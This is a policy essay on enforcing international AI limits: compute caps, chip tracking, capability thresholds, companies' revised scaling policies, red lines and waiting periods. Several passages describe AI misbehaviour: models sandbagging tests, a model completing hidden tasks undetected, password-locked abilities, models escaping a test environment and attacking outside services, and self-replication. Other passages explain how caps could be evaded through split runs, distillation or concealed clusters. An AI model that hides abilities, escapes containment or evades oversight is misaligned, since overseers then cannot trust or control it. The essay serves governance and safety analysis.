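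Frontier training compute also grew while people were writing these plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have required shutting down GPT-4. Two years later, *A Narrow Path* set its ban threshold a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP.

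Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes between four and five years. Epoch AI also estimated that the largest training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put it only about six months of growth below Aguirre's cap. The cap once left room for several larger models, but complying with it may by now require companies to use less compute than they already do.

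The spread of proposed limits confirms that no technical fact determines a particular number, but it is weaker evidence that people could not agree on one, because the drafters wrote separately and had no need to compromise. They also don't insist on their own figures. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revisit theirs, and Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* as well as his own plan in *Keep the Future Human*.

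But all of these people want strict limits, and governments would have more to bargain over. A common cap lets the country that is behind catch up, so the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP would affect how long the United States kept its lead. American companies would also lose much more under the lower cap, since they would have to train new models with much less compute than they had already used.

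### Compute triggers already in law

Legislators have had less trouble choosing a compute threshold when crossing it only creates duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2026. The EU has moved to delay other parts of the Act, such as the rules for AI in recruitment, but not these duties.

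California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order cannot repeal a state law.

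Neither law limits the size of model anyone may train. A trigger that is too low gives some developers unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap that is too low stops them from training the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that regulators need several kinds of threshold, because deciding which models to examine differs from deciding when to pause development.

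A compute threshold used only as a filter still needs revision as more developers reach it. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. The EU's trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cover many models no longer near the frontier.

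ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a stricter rule at the same threshold. Anyone wanting to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP would first need a licence, and applicants would have to explain in detail how they would reduce the risks. This rule is closer to a cap because a regulator could refuse the licence.

The legal research group LawAI argues in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compute thresholds, like speed limits, can be useful even though risk doesn't suddenly jump when they are crossed. But the EU and California have shown only that governments can agree on a compute figure when exceeding it has minor consequences.

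### How better algorithms erode a cap

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, much the same rate as the halving every eight months that Carlsmith cites. If it falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of C admits abilities that once took C × rᵗ. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a threefold fall, after four years

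10²⁴ × 3⁴ = 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers could then legally train a model as capable as one that had once needed eight times the EU's trigger for systemic risk.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. The 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models up to 2023, found that it halves every five to fourteen months. After four years, a training run under the cap could match one that once took about 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow end of that range, or about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the fast end. More recent data point to a faster fall. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year over the same four years, a run under the cap could match one that once took 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times the compute of the largest run of 2025.

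Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of average progress. Negotiators would have time to respond to steady progress, but another invention like the transformer could make a cap too high before they met.

### What a training cap misses

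A training cap leaves companies free to use more compute when they run a model. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. A company that had it produce 100 trillion tokens of research work would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap in the MIRI draft, without training anything. Aguirre would limit this with the cap on computing speed. Scher and colleagues would rather stop dangerous models from existing, because controls on use would be more invasive. Their approach works only if existing models are safe to run at large scale.

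Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. If the cap counts only the small model's own training, it misses most of the compute that produced those abilities. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes adding the larger model's training compute to the total. It would also count computation used to prepare the training data, tracing back to the last point where a person had changed the material significantly. This is fairer, but much harder to audit than a single run, because a developer who trained on text from the internet might not know which model had written it.

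Developers could also get around a limit by splitting up their training. If a limit of 10²³ FLOP applied separately to each round of post-training, ten rounds just below it would total almost 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators can prevent this by adding up the compute used over a model's whole history, as California does with fine-tuning.

Splitting a single run among many places is harder because the chips need to exchange data quickly. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. This is reassuring for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but less so for a very low cap, since 0.1% of the largest run of 2025 would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the MIRI draft's limit.

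A low cap may also stop useful work. ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model that can't plan a cyberattack or do AI research, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but somebody would then have to judge each case, which a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. Specialised models can also be harmful. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should face closer scrutiny even if it can do nothing else.

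### Lowering the cap

As algorithms improve, the obvious response is to lower the cap. Miotti's treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to review the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking scores on broad tests of ability. When a developer matches an earlier model's score with a third of the compute, regulators could cut the cap to a third of its level. They could do this without knowing which abilities are dangerous, but they would need tests that developers couldn't game.

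A falling cap soon becomes hard to enforce. To offset a threefold improvement each year, negotiators would have to cut a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in nine days, and the MIRI draft allows people to keep that many without registering them.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a secret data centre can be before inspectors are likely to miss it. The table combines their findings with how long hidden clusters would take to exceed a low and a high cap, at the speed assumed above.

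| Hidden cluster | Time to use 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to use 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites can usually find it unless the owner hides it |
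| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |

A government trying to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would need a site large enough to attract attention, but it could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with hardware that fits in a shipping container. A lower cap is therefore safer if everyone obeys it, but compliance is much harder to verify.

There is little evidence about how reliably data centres can be detected. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, especially if they have informants and sales records. But owners could make a site harder to find by disguising it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s.

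### Controlling chips as well as training runs

If governments knew where all the chips were, they could police a low cap without searching for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Tracking new chips is easier because few factories make them, and a government can halt production at a factory that inspectors can't monitor.

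Inside a registered data centre, inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues suggest cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning samples of the declared work to check the results. Inspectors could also require the operator to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so the chips could still run models for customers but not train a large one.

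These controls would be more intrusive than a rule about training. Foreign inspectors would need regular access to commercial data centres, where they might learn trade secrets. Armies and intelligence agencies have large clusters too, and would resist inspection even if they used them for something other than AI. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which could make other members suspicious. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

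Secure chips that report their own use might eventually replace some of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop such chips that could withstand tampering by a government. Until then, governments would have to rely on physical access, and the total number of chips could keep growing unless the agreement also limited production.

### Whether governments can police research

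The MIRI draft would restrict research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, into ways to train models outside monitored data centres, and into better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

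Even an imperfectly enforced ban on algorithm research could keep a compute cap effective for much longer. If the ban slowed algorithmic improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, then after four years a developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that would once have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 8 × 10²⁵. Negotiators could then go years without lowering the cap, and inspectors wouldn't have to look for ever smaller clusters.

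Fairly few people would need watching. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in six major model announcements and papers and got 2,708. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all. The number who could lead the development of a frontier model may be in the hundreds. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and reward whistleblowers. Inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs would also see the code, and an unfamiliar method in it would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

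Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a ban is normally a bad idea. It would stop people from making AI cheaper and more energy-efficient, and would put ordinary academic work at legal risk. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. The government also restricted encryption exports as weapons until 1996, yet strong encryption spread around the world. An algorithm is more like encryption than a bomb, because anyone who knows it can pass it on without any scarce material.

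Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but concede that a few researchers using common hardware might escape detection. Such a group might also develop an approach to AI that needs far less compute, which would defeat the cap. The ban therefore protects least against surprises, even though they are one of the main reasons for having it.

Headcounts also become less useful if AI can do most of the research. A company could then search for better algorithms by running its existing models on registered chips, without training anything or hiring anyone. Inspectors would have to find out what those models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run. They judged that models in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, but companies have since handed much more of their research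 to AI.

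## Capability thresholds and red lines

If AI does most of the research on new AI, limits on chips and researchers will restrain developers less and less. An agreement could instead limit what AI can do. It would ban specified abilities, or allow them only under strong safeguards, regardless of how much compute a developer had used.

Negotiators would have to name an ability, choose a test for it, set a pass mark, and state what happens when a model reaches it. A capability threshold requires the developer to stop or add safeguards at that point, while a red line forbids the ability or use outright.

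### Choosing an ability and a test

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six abilities, called tripwires, that should trigger action. Two are guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and helping a moderately funded state programme make far more damaging ones. Two others concern hacking, one concerns much cheaper mass persuasion, and the last is automating AI research.

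To qualify, an ability had to be one that AI might acquire fairly soon and that could plausibly cause enormous damage, which Karnofsky took to mean a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. It also had to be hard to guard against, because companies can adopt a safeguard that is easy to put in place without waiting for a threshold.

Karnofsky paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest practical tests of a dangerous ability. In one, an AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators normally start with an easier one that a dangerous model would also have to pass. A model that fails the easier test is probably safe in that respect, but passing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. If the model also passes the limit eval, no harder practical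 test remains, and Karnofsky would have developers assume that it probably has the dangerous ability.

### How Anthropic judged its biology threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon.

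The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The model's help is measured against what the team could have done with the best AI of 2023.

Evaluators can't ask people to build such a weapon, so they use safe tasks that need similar skills. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned viruses that infect only bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the test report that accompanies a new model:

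- In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. In the other, 14 of 16 said so.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The participants had therefore done about three weeks' work in the equivalent of two days, but had not produced plans that were likely to succeed. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

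Anthropic had made similar decisions all year, with varying confidence. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, again put the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 noted that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

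Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic named an ability, ran tests and planned a response, but deliberately set no pass mark. Since 2024 the company has weighed all the evidence instead of relying on tests specified in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger a response too early.

The lack of a pass mark has mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic acted before it was sure. It launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. Its planned response to CB-2 is mainly to extend existing protections to more kinds of use, which it had already begun. Blocking some questions is much less disruptive than halting development, so a government that had to stop its whole AI industry on the same evidence would have far more reason to dispute the result.

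A company can also decide on the right response and then fail to carry it out fully. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Each company's definition covers what the AI can do by itself and how much it speeds up progress.

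| Company and date of its rules | Automation | Acceleration | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Tighten security, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An AI research scientist surpasses humans | One model generation's progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
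| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Protect models better against theft and review safeguards before deployment |

These thresholds differ widely. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind gives no number. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, lists both of its thresholds as "not reached". Only OpenAI plans to halt development if its threshold is crossed.

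Even a doubling of the rate of AI progress is a later warning than it sounds, because algorithmic progress may already have tripled by then. Anthropic gives the example of a company that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which together are equivalent to 9 times as much compute (3 × 3). To double its rate of progress, the company would have to make two years' gains in one year, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three years' normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3).

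Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for this to happen. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product:

speed of discovery = √(labour × experiments)

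If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the speed of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for four to nine times, and thinks the figure may have risen to about ten as the easier discoveries ran out. AI is therefore doing a large part of the research by the time the overall pace of progress has doubled.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. The company was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the most likely speedup just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's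 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They estimated that its models' scores on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

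Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold defined in its own policy. Anthropic wrote in its IPO documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz criticizes the company for not treating Mythos 5.2 as crossing it. METR (2026) considered the separate question of whether that model could completely automate AI research, and thought it unlikely but was uncertain.

This threshold is numerical, and evaluators had unusual access to the company, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it because the estimate is close to two and its margin of error extends well to either side. An international limit would face the same problem whenever a model came close to the threshold. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that a limit applies as soon as the upper end of the estimate reaches two, a rule that would have required Anthropic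 to act.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The Chinese government could hardly accept a verdict based on evidence it wasn't allowed to see, and the American government would have the same difficulty with a verdict on a Chinese company.

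### What companies have rewritten since 2023

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy and the reasons for them, which shows how hard it is to keep a capability threshold fixed.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
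|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only further testing | At the level first chosen, the ability did not require them |
| October 2024 | It dropped a rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin in compute | The science of testing could not support a precise margin |
| March 2025 | It split its AI research threshold in two, and stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
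| February 2026 | It stopped promising to keep its own risk acceptable whatever competitors did | One company pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
| April 2026 | It specified that "doubling" meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | It ruled that AI's help does not cross the line if overall progress is steady or slowing | The line is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |

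Some of these changes are sensible corrections. Keeping the original threshold for replication would have meant acting on an ability that Anthropic no longer considered dangerous at that level. The July change also follows from the threshold's purpose, although AI could now do most of the research without crossing it, as long as something else was slowing progress.

The February change weakened Anthropic's promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk and it has yet to match them. It can still choose to pause at other times.

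Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite in a blog post. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from those passes that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Governments had also shifted their priorities towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.

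Two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic admitted that ruling out its models' ability to automate entry-level research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. The current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level research.

When OpenAI revised its rules in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks for catastrophic risk and said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. It also reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has mostly added thresholds, including one for harmful manipulation, but it too has written that its measures are worth much less if other developers don't adopt them.

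GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, thinks honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects any leading company to change a threshold if its model crosses it but seems harmless, but he would rather see companies honour thresholds even then. He also expects them to act on an obviously risky model that stays below the threshold. Public trust in a company's judgement may justify that flexibility, but rivals who distrust each other would probably see every revision as an excuse to continue.

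### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Governments could agree on common red lines that no company can rewrite. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, is an appeal for such an agreement by the end of 2026. Twelve Nobel laureates and ten former heads of state and ministers signed it, and its organisers also presented it to the Security Council.

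The appeal itself named no lines, but its website suggests some. Governments could forbid

- giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons,
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control,
- using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring,
- deploying AI that passes itself off as human,
- releasing AI hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure,
- deploying AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction,
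- building AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human permission, and
- building AI that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

Most of these concern how people use AI, and only the last two would directly restrict what developers may build. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any of them in response to the Call.

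Critics doubt that some of the red lines have a clear meaning. Companies already use AI to write code, design hardware and evaluate models, so AI is helping to improve AI. If the red line on self-improvement forbids only improvement without human permission, a company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposes, which would hardly slow the company down. Critics also ask why the examples don't include superintelligence, since narrower bans might not restrain a system that far exceeded human ability.

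We may already have crossed other red lines. People use chatbots to impersonate humans every day. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, they did much of what the red line against AI agents that hack was meant to prevent. But OpenAI had not released the models and the damage was small, so its lawyers could reasonably argue that the company had not crossed that line.

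Supporters of the Call accept that vague red lines are easy to shift later. They propose to compare the thresholds that companies have already published, merge them into a common minimum, and publicly track how close each model is to reaching it. Legislators would write the prohibition into law and let technical bodies update the tests. On the question about superintelligence, supporters reply that a red line has to come before the point of no return, and that self-improvement is a likely route to that point.

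Supporters also warn against drawing red lines too early. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, but supporters now think banning models as capable as its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. A few such mistakes could make governments ignore the next warning.

Supporters suggested starting by harmonising OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold at the time was AI making as much progress in one year as it made in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic reworded it in February, April and July 2026. The supporters' plan is still the right kind of answer to the charge of vagueness, but it depends on companies keeping their definitions unchanged long enough for governments to adopt them.

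### How a model can pass a line before anyone acts

A clear line with a good test can still fail, because evaluators measure a model only at certain moments and in certain conditions.

Capability tests come after training, and often after the company has started using the model. METR reached its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 from an early version on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. If a company learns at this stage that its model has crossed a red line, it has already built what the agreement was supposed to prevent. It can delete the model or lock it away, but it still knows how to build another.

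Scores can also rise quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Humans could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That is an average rise of almost nine percentage points a month. At that rate, if inspectors tested every six months, scores could go from well below a pass mark of 50% to well above it between two inspections.

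In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Engineers can raise a model's score without a new training run by giving it better instructions, tools, memory or more time to think. A model that passes inspection may therefore have a forbidden ability months later. Inspectors can allow for this by testing with the best tools available and leaving a safety margin, but nobody knows how much better next year's tools will be.

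Evaluators sometimes fail to bring out a model's full abilities even with existing methods. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But the model was unusually good at controlling its visible reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, so this result is weaker evidence that it did not sandbag than it would be for a less capable model.

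There is some evidence that testers can overcome deliberate underperformance. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. Inspectors who only questioned such a model would miss the ability. To find it, they would need permission to retrain the model, and companies and governments would be reluctant to give foreign inspectors that much access.

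Negotiators could allow for all these delays by setting the line early, at the pass mark of an easier test, but models already pass many of the easy tests. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research no longer distinguish between its models. Negotiators must therefore choose between a line that some models have already crossed and a later one that a model could cross before anyone noticed. People who want to halt soon can accept the early line, but those who want to continue will object that passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

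### Composite indices as a common yardstick

A single test wears out, so some researchers combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, places models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Its method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

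1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and one that is 2 points better should score 88%. Models 4 and 6 points better should score 98.2% and 99.8%, a difference that is easily lost in noise. An index therefore needs harder tests as models approach 100% on the old ones, and its maintainers can add them while keeping the same scale.

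An index of broad ability would give negotiators one number to bargain over and let them compare American and Chinese models. Because broad ability has risen fairly steadily, the index could also serve as an early warning. But a model that is excellent at virology and mediocre overall could still score below the limit.

Companies can game an index by training their models on questions similar to the ones it uses. When METR included other companies' models, Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. If so, the index overrates the rivals' models.

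Companies now want high scores to attract customers, but an agreement that limited scores would make them want low ones. A developer could train its model to fail some of the tests in the index while keeping the skills it cared about. If the limit applied to the rate of progress, a company could also exaggerate its earlier scores so that later growth looked smaller. Inspectors could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and choosing among them at random. The United States and China would both have to trust whoever wrote the secret tests, so experts from each country might write half.

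Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal data. That is reasonable for a company tracking its own progress, but a treaty would need one version that no party could change alone.

### Which lines rivals might accept

The proposed ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the clearest of the red lines and the easiest to accept. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The ban would be hard to verify, and it would not stop anyone from building more capable AI.

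Rival countries also share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, since an epidemic could spread to both. They could probably agree on which ability is dangerous, but it is too late to ban every model that has it, because Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for this ability. An agreement would therefore have to require safeguards on such models. This would be harder on companies such as DeepSeek that let anyone download their models, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Joint tests would also be sensitive, since a country that shares a good test of weapons knowledge reveals what it knows.

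A red line at automated AI research would do the most to prevent a runaway process, but rivals would find it the hardest to accept, because it would restrict the ability most valuable to a company or country that wants to lead and because the best evidence about that ability is secret. Measuring what a model can do would be easier than measuring how much it speeds up research, which requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI. Negotiators could choose a fixed set of research projects and forbid any model that completes more than a stated share of them without human help. The projects would have to be hard enough that current models fail them and similar enough to real research that the results are meaningful.

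Self-replication comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Inspectors can put a model in a closed network and test whether it gains access to another computer, copies itself there and keeps running without help. The result is close to a yes or no, and the test reveals few trade secrets. No government benefits from AI that spreads beyond its control, and prominent Chinese and Western scientists have jointly endorsed a red line on self-replication. The parties would have to agree on how well defended the test network should be, because copying a file to an unprotected computer is easy.

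Anthropic's decision to downgrade its replication threshold shows the weakness of using replication as the stopping point. A model could pass the test without being dangerous, or be dangerous without passing it. The stopping point would be partly a matter of convention, like the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, but it would give two governments something definite to check, which most published thresholds do not.

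## Limits on pace and on estimated risk

An inspector can see whether a model has copied itself to another computer, but there is no comparable moment when AI starts to improve AI. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have used models for years to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person taking part or understanding the process. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should let it. Legislators therefore need "a principled way to draw a line" between the two ends.

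Leading companies give different accounts of how far along this spectrum they are. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Anthropic had estimated in August that AI had almost doubled the company's pace. If an agreement took effect when AI "began" to accelerate research, honest companies could disagree about whether that had happened.

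IFP favours an "if-then" rule that would set a threshold for each kind of automated research that is likely to cause severe harm. It mainly wants to prevent jumps as large as the one it sees in Claude Mythos from happening every day. IFP has not chosen which kinds of research to cover or where to set the thresholds, so its plan has the same difficulties as capability thresholds.

A limit on the pace of AI development can apply at every stage, so nobody has to identify the moment when automated research becomes dangerous. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve but warns that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. The most concrete proposals limit either how soon a company may use a new model in its research or how much compute it may use for research.

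### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company must wait a set time before using its newest model to develop later ones. Amodei proposes that US law set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and in the summer AI Futures Project suggested nine months. A company could still sell the new model in the meantime, so the public might get it before the company's own researchers did. If the model had the wrong goals, the wait would postpone its chance to sabotage research or train its successor to share those goals.

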